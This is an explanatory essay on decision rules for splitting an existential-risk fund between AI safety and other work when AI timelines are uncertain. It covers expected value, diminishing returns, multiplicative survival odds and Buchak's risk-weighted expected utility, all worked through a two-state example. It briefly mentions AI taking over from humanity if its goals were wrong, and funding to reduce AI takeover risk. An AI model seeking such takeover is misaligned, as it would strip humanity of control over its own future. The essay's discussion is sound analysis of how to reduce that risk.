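# Risk-averse decision rules for dividing existential-risk funding when AI timelines are uncertain

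## The funding choice and what risk aversion can mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Advanced artificial intelligence, pandemics and nuclear war may each pose one. A philanthropic fund that wants to reduce the total danger has to divide its budget between AI work, such as research on keeping powerful systems under human control, and other work, such as disease surveillance, vaccine development and arms control.

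The standard method for a choice like this is to maximise expected value, which is the average of an option's possible values, each weighted by its probability. Some risk-averse rules instead give extra weight to bad outcomes, some give extra weight to the chance that a grant achieves nothing, and some mark down options whose probabilities nobody knows well. These rules can recommend quite different splits of the same budget.

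Much of the uncertainty is about when AI will have transformative effects on the world, and AI timelines are probability distributions over that date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts AI as transformative when it causes changes on the scale of a civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold for its importance to planning, because people want most of their plans to produce results before it, and plans that mature afterwards will probably be heavily disrupted.

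The arrival of transformative AI affects the value of work on pandemics or nuclear weapons. For example, a ten-year programme to build laboratories that detect new pathogens early may never produce its benefits if transformative AI arrives in year three. An AI catastrophe would make the programme irrelevant, and even a transition that went well could make the laboratories obsolete or eliminate the institutions that had agreed to run them.

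Ord estimates the loss for a book, which he reckons takes about five years to have real impact. He gives transformative AI roughly a 1-in-5 chance of coming within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have put on it. He mostly has projects within the AI field in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to any slow programme. It harshly assumes that results arriving after transformative AI are worth nothing. The size of the loss also depends entirely on the 1-in-5 estimate, and somebody who thought the chance was one in two would have to halve the book's value.

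The value of AI work depends on timelines in the opposite way. Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, so direct work has an extra multiplier today. If AI arrives late, other people will have had years to join in, and the leading companies and core techniques may have changed. Work fitted closely to today's systems then loses some of its value.

### How far the forecasts spread

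The shortest prominent forecasts became much shorter in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027. This is roughly the stage at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

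A report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, influenced the group most. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model forecast gave a probability of under 4% to an AI-driven speed-up of the size the group inferred from the report.

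The evidence behind this is hard for outsiders to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important data. OpenAI published richer data in the same month and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the fast forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. The blogger thezvi takes the fast forecasts seriously in *Quickly, There’s No Time* but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

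Like the AI Futures group, senior people at Google DeepMind have shortened their timelines, though by less. They are forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI at about human level across intellectual tasks. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By the autumn of 2026 his estimate was two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Another co-founder, Shane Legg, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported in late November.

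A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly gave a forecast at the long end of the range. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it did. Most experts expected it to happen, and the median year reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was 2050. Informed people in 2026 therefore gave central estimates more than twenty years apart.

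Part of the difference comes from terminology, since a superhuman AI researcher, AGI and transformative AI are three milestones that could fall years apart. In October the outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. A small online survey can't establish when AGI will arrive, but it shows that researchers given the same definition can disagree about whether it already has.

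Ord responds to this kind of disagreement by arguing that people should have "broad timelines", a distribution spread over many years. One reason is that too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. That confidence would mean assuming that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Another reason is that the forecasters themselves are unsure. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

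He wrote before the November updates. An 80% interval that starts at three years leaves only a 10% chance of anything sooner, and a reader persuaded by METR's report will want a higher one. The case for a wide interval is harder to overturn. In its August update, the AI Futures Project published Brendan Halstead's forecast for an "automated coder", a system that a leading company would fire its human software engineers rather than give up. Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that it comes later, even if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. By November he had joined the forecast for 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). When estimates shift by a year or more within months, a narrow distribution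 around any of them looks unwise.

The record suggests that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical prediction, did worst along with the general public, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. An earlier 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that no forecast seemed especially reliable. These findings are a much stronger reason to shift a broad distribution earlier than to narrow it.

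### A fund with two possible futures

A small example makes it possible to compare decision rules on equal terms. All its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The example reduces the range of dates to two states. In EARLY, transformative AI arrives before most other catastrophic-risk work pays off, and in LATE it arrives after. The central probability of EARLY is 0.5, which is about what Ord's median of 2038 would imply for a programme that began in 2026 and took twelve years to mature. With the AI Futures group's numbers, the probability would be well above 0.5.

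The fund gives a share *x* of its budget to AI work and the remaining 1 − *x* to other work. The first three rows below show how much the fund adds to humanity's chance of survival, in hundredths of a percentage point. "Survival" here means avoiding an existential catastrophe.

| | EARLY | LATE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fund to AI work | 10 | 2 |
| Whole fund to other work | 1 | 6 |
| Share *x* to AI work | 1 + 9*x* | 6 − 4*x* |
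| Chance of survival without the fund | 70% | 90% |

The third row follows from the first two. In EARLY, the AI share contributes 10*x* and the rest contributes 1 − *x*, for a total of 1 + 9*x*. In LATE, they contribute 2*x* and 6(1 − *x*), for a total of 6 − 4*x*. An even split therefore adds 5.5 in EARLY and 4 in LATE. Moving another tenth of the budget to AI work adds 0.9 in EARLY and subtracts 0.4 in LATE, so no single split is best in both states.

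The bottom row shows the world's chance of survival before counting the fund's effect. It is lower in EARLY because everybody has less time to prepare. Spending the fund's whole budget on AI work would raise the chance of survival in EARLY from 70% to 70.10%. The gap between the two states is 20 percentage points, which is 200 times as large as that 0.1-point increase.

The example simplifies timelines by dividing them into early and late. Real timelines have no sharp line between the two, and a programme that matures in four years faces different odds from one that takes fifteen. The example also treats the fund's effects within each state as known, but a grant-maker would have to guess at those too.

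### What a funder might be averse to

"Risk-averse" can describe at least three attitudes. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, the opening post of a research series on how to choose between causes, distinguishes aversion to bad outcomes, to making no difference, and to unclear probabilities. A person can have any one of these without the others.

Risk aversion about the world gives extra weight to worse outcomes for the whole world. In the example, the bad state is EARLY, which has a 70% chance of survival, and it stays the bad state however the fund spends its money. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the best-known formal version of this attitude.

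Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to the possibility that one's own action achieves little or does harm. The background no longer matters, only what the fund adds, which is 1 + 9*x* in EARLY and 6 − 4*x* in LATE. This changes which state counts as the bad one. A fund that has put everything into AI work does least good in LATE, where it adds 2, while a fund that has put everything into other work does least good in EARLY, where it adds 1. A funder who has put everything into AI work and dreads having wasted the money may therefore worry most about LATE, even though humanity is fairly safe in that state.

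Ambiguity aversion concerns the evidence behind the 0.5 probability. One funder might choose that figure from a long record of similar cases, and another because experts disagree and the middle seemed fair. The expected values are the same, but an ambiguity-averse funder treats the two cases differently and prefers options whose expected value varies less across the probabilities they cannot rule out. Forecasts give little help in estimating the probability precisely, which matters a great deal for a grant that does well in only EARLY or only LATE, but not at all for one that does equally well in both.

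These attitudes could all be called cautious, but they don't all favor the same choice in a case from Rethink Priorities about helping insects. There are a great many insects, but the chance that they can feel anything is low. A donor who is averse to bad worlds has an added reason to help them, because the suffering of trillions of insects would be terrible if it were real. A donor who is averse to making no difference has a reason not to fund this work, because the money would probably achieve nothing. An ambiguity-averse donor also decides against it, because the probability of sentience is largely a guess.

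People often confuse these attitudes to uncertainty with the diminishing value of money. An extra thousand dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so someone may refuse an even bet of a thousand dollars simply because losing would hurt more than winning would help. The equivalent in philanthropy is diminishing returns: the tenth million spent in a field usually does less good than the first, because the best projects are already funded. A fund facing such returns may have reason to spread its budget even if it knows every outcome in advance, whatever its attitude to uncertainty. The example excludes this effect by assuming linear returns, so that each further dollar does as much good as the one before. Any split a rule recommends in the example must therefore come from the rule itself.

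### Dominance and fixed shares

Sometimes two options can be ranked without any view on how much risk to accept. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and likelier to reach some level. With EARLY and LATE equally probable, this is what the fund adds if it does not divide its budget:

- All to AI work: an even chance of 10 or 2.
- All to other work: an even chance of 6 or 1.

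Both options are certain to add at least 1, but only AI work is certain to add at least 2. Both have an even chance of adding 6 or more, but only AI work can add 10. AI work therefore dominates, even though other work does better in LATE, because the test depends only on the probability of reaching each level of value, regardless of which state produces it.

AI work's dominance is fragile. It disappears if the probability of EARLY falls to 0.49, because other work then has the better chance of adding at least 6. AI work also does not dominate an even split of the budget, which is certain to add at least 4. If the options are scored by the total chance of survival in each state, including the background chance, AI work gives 70.10% or 90.02% and other work gives 70.01% or 90.06%. Neither then dominates, because AI work has the better low figure and other work has the better high one.

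Funders often handle a choice like this by reserving part of the budget, called a bucket, for one kind of work. A split counts as a fixed share in this sense only if it gives something to both sides and stays the same when the probability of EARLY changes moderately, say from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6.

A fund can pass one test and fail the other. A fund that puts everything into AI work whether the probability of EARLY is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 has a very steady policy, but it gives the other side nothing. A fund that sets the AI share equal to that probability always gives something to both sides, but it has to redraw its budget whenever the forecasters change their minds, which in 2026 would have meant several times in one year. A fund that gives AI work 40% at all three probabilities passes both tests.

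## Expected value and when it already splits the money

If *p* is the probability of EARLY, the fund in the example gets this expected value from giving a share *x* of its budget to AI work:

*p*(1 + 9*x*) + (1 − *p*)(6 − 4*x*) = 6 − 5*p* + (13*p* − 4)*x*.

The funder controls only *x*, so the best split depends on the sign of 13*p* − 4. When *p* exceeds 4/13, or about 31%, every extra dollar for AI work raises the expected value, so the whole budget should go there. Below 4/13 it should all go to other work, and at exactly 4/13 all splits are equally good.

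At the central probability of 0.5, AI work has an expected value of 6, an even split 4.75 and other work 3.5. Including the background chance of survival doesn't change this ranking, because it averages 80% whatever the fund does and so raises every score by the same amount.

Near the threshold, a fund switches its entire budget for very little gain. At a probability of 0.30, other work has an expected value of 4.5 and AI work 4.4, while at 0.32 AI work leads with 4.56 to 4.40. The gap widens farther from the threshold, but moving even farther away doesn't change the allocation. A fund that raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.8 after reading the latest forecasts would keep the same budget, because AI work already had all of it.

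The length of the competing pandemic or arms-control programme can matter more than whose AI forecast is used. Ord's median of 2038 implies a probability of about 0.5 that transformative AI arrives before a twelve-year programme finishes, which favours AI work. For a five-year programme, the probability is 0.2, because he gives a 1-in-5 chance of transformative AI within five years. If the payoffs in the example also held for the shorter programme, the other work would have the higher expected value, 5 to 3.6, even though the timelines are the same.

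### Diminishing returns

Linear returns are a poor description of most fields. Suppose instead that the effect of each kind of work grows with the square root of its share, so that a field needs four times the money to do twice as much good. The figures in the example now serve as multipliers, and the expected value becomes

(2 + 8*p*)√*x* + (6 − 5*p*)√(1 − *x*).

The first bracket, *A*, is the average worth of AI work across the two states, and the second, *B*, is the average worth of other work. The best split is where the last dollar does equal good in either kind of work, which gives AI work a share of *A*² / (*A*² + *B*²). At a probability of 0.5, *A* is 6 and *B* is 3.5, so AI work gets 36/48.25 of the budget, or 75%.

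The table also includes logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of a field's money adds the same amount of good.

| Probability of EARLY | AI share, linear | AI share, square root | AI share, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 63% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 84% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 90% | 75% |

Under both curves, the funder gives money to each side at every probability shown, even without risk aversion of any kind. But under square-root returns the AI share rises from 63% to 84% as the probability goes from 0.4 to 0.6, so the split fails the second test for a bucket. The AI share also rises under logarithmic returns, but by less.

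However, a fund that kept AI work at 75% while the probability moved to 0.4 or 0.6 would lose less than 1% of the expected value it could have had. A foundation that finds it expensive to reopen its budget, or to start and stop grants, could therefore hold the share steady for a while on expected-value grounds alone. This argument weakens as the probability moves further.

How much a fund should spread its money depends a lot on the shape of the returns curve. If effects grew with the share raised to the power 0.9, which is nearly a straight line, AI work would get over 99% of the money at a probability of 0.5. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* describes logarithmic returns as fairly conservative for altruistic projects, partly because a donor with a second million has time to look for good uses for it. That suggests a straighter curve than the logarithmic one, and a less even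 split. But donors have less time to look in EARLY, so the returns to AI work may fall off faster than in LATE.

Diminishing returns barely matter to a small donor. If a field already spends hundreds of millions of dollars, the next thousand does almost exactly as much good as the thousand after it. *The one charity theorem* uses this to argue that a small donor should give everything to the recipient where the next dollar does the most good, as long as the good done varies smoothly with each gift. This holds even when the donor is unsure which recipient that is, because they can average over the uncertainty and choose the one with the highest expected good per dollar. Smoothness can fail, for instance if a project needs a minimum sum before it can start.

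*Give to multiple charities?* (2013) describes an elderly man who sent a $3 cheque to each of 75 charities. Each cheque cost more than $3 to process, so his $225 in donations lost the charities money. It also acknowledges that very large donors do have to divide their giving.

Snowden (2019) makes a similar distinction in *Should we give to more than one charity?* He rejects risk aversion on other people's behalf and holds that, in simple cases, a donor maximises expected value by giving to one charity. In more realistic cases, he finds several reasons to split donations that are consistent with maximising expected value, and he thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions, which presumably include the fund in the example.

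EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* lists some reasons for a risk-neutral donor to split gifts. Returns can diminish, actively giving to several charities may teach a donor more about each, and new evidence may change which one looks best. A risk-neutral donor can also lose motivation on finding that a gift did much less than expected. Snowden (2015) examined whether risk aversion can justify an altruist in splitting gifts, modelled giving over time, and concluded that some short-term caution may be a reasonable way to protect one's motivation to give later. That seems more relevant to a person than to a foundation with staff and a board.

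The chance to learn could justify spreading money quite widely. Tomasik recommends trying many charity start-ups to see which work, including some that look worse at first, in case they prove better. In the example, a fund that must choose now at a probability of 0.5 can expect 6. If it could discover the state first, it would expect 8, the average of 10 and 6, so it could spend a tenth of its budget on finding out and still expect 7.2.

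However, nobody can pay to make that discovery. Ord thinks that uncertainty about timelines will probably last until it is too late for all but the bluntest responses. A funder is more likely to learn whether a particular laboratory or research group is good, and a small trial grant can help with that even if AI timelines remain just as uncertain.

### Why survival probabilities multiply

The example measures every grant by what it adds to the total chance of survival. Grant-makers more often hear how much a project would reduce a single risk, such as a percentage point off the risk from AI or from pandemics, which is different from what it adds to the total. Humanity has to survive every existential risk it faces, so if the risks are independent, the total chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

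Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and the risk from everything else is 5%. The chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. Cutting the AI risk to 19% raises it to 0.81 × 0.95, a gain of 0.95 percentage points. Cutting the other risk to 4% raises it to 0.80 × 0.96, a gain of 0.80 points. A point off the larger risk is worth about 19% more because preventing an AI catastrophe saves the future as long as nothing else ends it, which is 95% likely, while preventing a pandemic saves the future only if AI does not end it, which is 80% likely.

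The funder averages over EARLY and LATE rather than multiplying across them, because only one of those states will occur. Risks within each state do multiply, and the entries in the example already include this multiplication.

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to divide a budget among independent risks when returns are linear. For each risk, the funder divides the current chance of surviving it by how much that chance would rise if the whole budget were spent on it. The funder spends first on the risk with the lowest ratio. Each dollar spent there raises that risk's ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the funder splits further spending between the two risks.

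Because survival probabilities multiply, splitting a budget can therefore be best even with linear returns, but only if the budget can change the risks a lot. Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of surviving each of two risks, and a fund can add 40 percentage points to either. Putting everything into one gives 80% × 40%, or 32%, while an even split gives 60% × 60%, or 36%. The effect is far smaller for a fund that can reduce each risk by at most a tenth of a point. If the whole budget could take 0.1 points off a 20% AI risk or 0.06 points off a 5% other risk, the ratios of survival probability to points gained would be 800 for AI and about 1,583 for the other risk. Spending the entire budget on AI would raise its ratio only to 801, still far below the other, so other work would get nothing.

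The effect is also smaller when the risks are smaller. When a commenter on the EA Forum objected that real extinction risks are small enough to simply add together, Elga largely agreed. By his calculation, slightly raising a 90% chance of survival is worth 10% more than raising a 99% chance by the same amount, or about 24% more if the lower chance is 80%. A funder who thinks AI risk is 20% should correct for this. If a funder thinks every risk is below a few per cent, errors in estimating what the grants do will be much larger than the correction.

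### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people find the best split. They asked online participants in the United States to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three independent risks. For each risk, participants saw how likely the disaster was and how much the full budget would reduce that likelihood. Each participant received six problems from a set of 120.

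In the first experiment, 783 people completed the task and passed an attention check. On average, they spread the money too evenly. Their allocations averaged 1.03 on a measure of spread, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations and about 1.10 for an equal three-way division. They gave more to the risks that spending reduced more, but adjusted much too little for how dangerous each risk already was.

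A simple formula that weighs danger and responsiveness separately matched participants' average choices better than the optimal rule did, with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.74. The choices also didn't fit the pattern expected if participants were adding the survival chances instead of multiplying them. Somebody who did that would put everything into the risk that responded best to money.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to help participants by telling them how much the projects raised the chance of avoiding each disaster. One group of 492 people also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance, which is the information the optimal rule needs. Allocations still missed the best split by a wide margin. In the group shown this factor, 59% of the people who began failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other group, which had 797 people,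 and in the first experiment. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk.

These 2,072 people were members of the public, and many of the problems they faced were extreme because the researchers drew the survival chances at random between 1% and 99%. The commenter who wrote to Elga calculated that, in one illustrative problem, humanity had less than a 0.1% chance of survival before any spending. In problems like that, the multiplying effect is far stronger than most funders believe it is.

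Also, the participants' even spreading was an error only because returns in the experiment were linear, an assumption Elga and colleagues call unrealistic in most real settings. With diminishing returns, some of that spreading would have been right. The experiment gives funders good reason to distrust an intuitive split, but it can't show that a particular foundation's split is too even.

### When one catastrophe changes the value of averting another

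The economics paper *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) uses a different argument to reach a related conclusion about disasters that destroy part of what a society consumes but leave survivors. In its simplest example, two catastrophes are each certain to halve consumption at a future date unless society pays to avert them, and people value an extra unit of consumption more when they are poor.

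Society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and at the future date, to avert either one of the two catastrophes, but only 60% to avert both, because sacrifices hurt more as people get poorer. If each costs 35% to avert, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society does best by averting exactly one. In a case with three catastrophes, the best policy is to avert two and leave the one that society would choose if it could avert only one.

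Both disasters in the two-catastrophe example are certain, so the result doesn't depend on attitudes to uncertainty. It comes from the falling value of extra consumption and the size of the projects. Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary test works for a few projects that are small compared with the economy, which describes most philanthropic grants. Their full model does include uncertainty. When they apply it to seven hazards, including a virus, bioterrorism and earthquakes, which ones are worth averting depends in a complicated way on society's risk aversion and patience, as Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* notes.

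The effect of a second threat depends on whether anyone would survive. In their model, society would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40% if there were a second, because the second would leave people poorer and make each remaining unit of consumption more valuable. With extinction, a second threat has the opposite effect. Cutting AI risk by one percentage point would raise the chance of survival by a full point if there were no other dangers, but raises it by only 0.95 points if something else poses a 5% risk. The economists' conclusion that a second threat makes averting the first more valuable may therefore apply to a pandemic that kills 5% of humanity, but the reverse is true for one that kills everybody.

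### What a grant is worth on each timeline

So far the example has assumed that a point of survival is equally valuable in EARLY and LATE. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) questions that. It uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline is correct. A funder should multiply leverage by the probability of that timeline.

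Many people assume that leverage is highest if AI comes soon, because fewer people are working on the problem and the danger of AI taking over is greater. The note accepts both points, but adds that the benefit of preventing a takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by the value of the future without one, which may depend on when AI arrives.

Two contributors estimated this value for full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They multiplied together rough probabilities of avoiding extreme concentrations of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of collective judgement. One got 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 for the three dates, and the other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The estimates are far apart, but both contributors put 2035 highest, roughly 30% to 50% above 2027. A very fast transition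 makes it easier for a handful of people to seize control, and a very late one gives authoritarian governments more influence.

Whether short timelines should still take priority depends on what a person can contribute. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by up to about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage that. Money is harder to use quickly, since new projects have to find and train people, and a slower transition might let funders pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety. Forethought therefore advises funders to aim closer to 2035. For work that improves the future without reducing takeover risk, it tentatively favours dates as late as 2045, because such work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which looks more likely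 with longer to prepare.

These estimates change the threshold for AI work in the example. If LATE futures are 1.5 times as valuable as EARLY ones, the threshold rises from 31% to 40%. The 2045 estimates are also relevant because LATE begins around 2038. The less favourable of them makes a LATE future only two-thirds as valuable as an EARLY one, which lowers the threshold to 23%. At a probability of 0.5, the linear fund still gives everything to AI work in both cases. With square-root returns, the AI share changes from 75% to 63% in the first case and 84% in the second.

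The fund would choose those same shares at probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Probability and value enter the sum only as a product, so making a state 50% more valuable changes the split exactly as much as raising its odds by 50%. Arguments about the quality of the future can therefore change a budget as much as a year of new forecasts, though they rest on thinner evidence. The contributors describe several of their inputs as guesses they could not fully explain, and say they could easily have put the short timeline first if they had repeated the exercise on another day.

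### How much of "hedging" is expected value

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises governments, academics and civil society to hedge against early AI by putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than the probabilities alone justify. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone further and may be betting on early AI. He wants their collective portfolio to keep projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities and which now has more than 10,000 members.

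Much of this advice needs no risk aversion. In the square-root version of the example, a fund that gives EARLY a probability of 0.3 maximises expected value by spending 49% on AI work. The share is well above 30% because AI work does five times as much good in EARLY as in LATE, so it is not evidence of hedging. Ord's observation that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later raises the value of acting early, which the expected-value calculation already includes.

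The case for slow projects also rests on ordinary expected value. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first. The best option is often several times better than the runner-up. A project three times as valuable as the next best would still be the better choice if the chance of early AI halved its expected value.

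Some work also keeps its value when the forecast is wrong. Forethought points out that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI comes late. A funder should count that benefit in LATE, which makes the case for such research depend less on EARLY. Switching to long-timeline work later is harder, because a fund that waits until it knows AI is late before starting a ten-year programme loses the years it waited.

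A hedge in the stricter sense gives up some expected value to do better in one state. With linear returns and a 0.3 probability of EARLY, moving the whole budget from other work to AI work gains 9 in EARLY, loses 4 in LATE and lowers the expected value from 4.5 to 4.4. Ord describes early AI as the case in which "we are least prepared", which could be either an expected-value reason or a risk-averse reason to spend more on EARLY. If money does more good there because preparation is poor, expected value justifies the shift towards EARLY. A funder who has already counted that benefit but wants to spend still more because EARLY is the worse world is being risk-averse about the world.

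The same test applies to money held back for LATE. At a probability of 0.5 with linear returns, a fund that reserves a fifth of its budget for other work adds 8.2 in EARLY and 2.8 in LATE, compared with 10 and 2 if it spends everything on AI work. The reserve lowers its expected value from 6 to 5.5. Diminishing returns could justify the reserve, and so could something the fund expects to learn from it. Without a reason like these, the fund gives up a twelfth of its expected effect to make the two outcomes less unequal.

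## Risk-weighted expected utility applied to the state of the world

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) uses a function to specify how much expected value a funder will give up to guard against worse futures. The function represents how much weight the funder gives to improvements that occur only if things go well.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, explains the rule with the example of a trip to the beach. The trip's utility, a number for how good it is, is 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather. The respective probabilities of these conditions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the trip's expected utility is 4.

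We can also get 4 by starting with the worst outcome and adding the possible gains, weighted by their probabilities. The trip is certain to be worth at least 2. There is a 0.8 chance that the weather is at least warm, which adds 1, and a 0.4 chance that it is hot, which adds another 3. The total is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

REU uses these steps but applies a risk function, *r*, to each probability before multiplying. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the 0.4 becomes 0.16. The trip is then worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

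For any number of outcomes, ordered from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *u*ₙ, the formula is

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁),

where *P*₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as *u*₂, and so on. The risk function has to turn 0 into 0 and 1 into 1, and it can't fall as the probability rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

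A risk-averse person has a convex risk function, one that curves upwards like *p*² and shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. Squaring reduces 0.8 by a fifth but 0.4 by three-fifths, so good results that need a lot of luck count for less. In the beach example, cold weather gets a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.2, warm weather 0.48 instead of 0.4, and hot weather 0.16 instead of 0.4. An outcome's weight depends on its rank among the outcomes as well as its probability.

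A birdwatcher example from *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) helps show how much caution a given risk function implies. The birdwatcher enjoys each new species as much as the one before. One nature reserve will certainly show her 49 new species, and another offers an even chance of 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49. If her risk function is *p* raised to some power, any power above about 1.03 makes her choose the certain 49. At a power of 1.5, the gamble is worth about 35 certain species to her, and at a power of 2 it is worth 25.

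This differs from the diminishing value of money, because each bird is worth the same to her. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a pair of choices, adapted from the economist Maurice Allais, that diminishing value can't explain. Someone prefers a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. Under expected utility, the first preference implies that the large benefit is worth less than twice the small one, but the second implies that it is worth more than twice as much. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², both preferences make sense as long as the large benefit is worth between 4 and 200 times the small one.

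### Insurance, steady work and lottery tickets

Buchak finds that risk aversion about the state of the world favours a long shot at preventing a nuclear war over proven work such as distributing mosquito nets, the opposite of what many people would expect from a cautious donor. She compares three programmes that add the same expected value to a world that could turn out terrible (worth −100), neutral (0) or wonderful (100).

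"Existential insurance", such as a campaign against nuclear weapons or for pandemic precautions, lowers the probability of the terrible outcome by one percentage point. A "steady increase programme" adds slightly more than 1 to the value of the neutral outcome. An "existential lottery" raises the probability of the wonderful outcome by one percentage point, as a programme to colonise Mars might. Each option adds 1 to expected utility, so a risk-neutral donor is indifferent between them.

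A risk-avoidant donor prefers the insurance to the steady programme and the steady programme to the lottery. For illustration, if the terrible and wonderful outcomes each have a probability of 5%, and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the insurance adds 1.91 to REU, the steady programme 1.00 and the lottery 0.11. A risk-seeking donor has the reverse ranking, so no donor who is consistently risk-avoidant or consistently risk-seeking ranks the steady programme first.

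This comparison assumes that the programmes have equal expected value, but real programmes may differ enough to outweigh the effect of risk aversion. Buchak also notes that the ranking depends on how the donor adds up value. For example, a donor may doubt that a nuclear war would be so much worse than the present, which already includes extreme poverty and early deaths.

The comparison is of little help to a fund that has already decided to work on existential risk. AI safety and pandemic prevention are both insurance, so risk aversion strengthens the case for each over malaria nets or Mars but doesn't yet favour one over the other.

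### When the only outcomes are survival and extinction

Suppose that survival is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and nothing else matters. The formula then has only one step above the worst outcome:

REU = 0 + *r*(probability of survival) × (1 − 0) = *r*(probability of survival).

If the risk function always rises with probability, the split with the highest chance of survival has both the highest REU and the highest expected value. Funders would therefore choose this split however risk-averse or risk-seeking they are.

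At a probability of 0.5 for EARLY, the fund in the running example can raise the chance of survival to 80.06% by giving everything to AI work, 80.0475% by splitting the money evenly, or 80.035% by giving everything to other work. Squaring these figures gives about 0.64096, 0.64076 and 0.64056, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The splits that are best under expected value therefore remain best, with either linear or square-root returns.

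This may seem odd, because EARLY is the more dangerous state and a risk-averse funder ought to care about that. Such a funder could instead apply the risk function to the two states, treating a 70% chance of survival as a bad outcome and a 90% chance as a good one. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and both states equally likely, EARLY would get a weight of 0.75. The threshold for AI work would fall from 31% to about 17%, and its share under square-root returns would rise from 75% to 93%.

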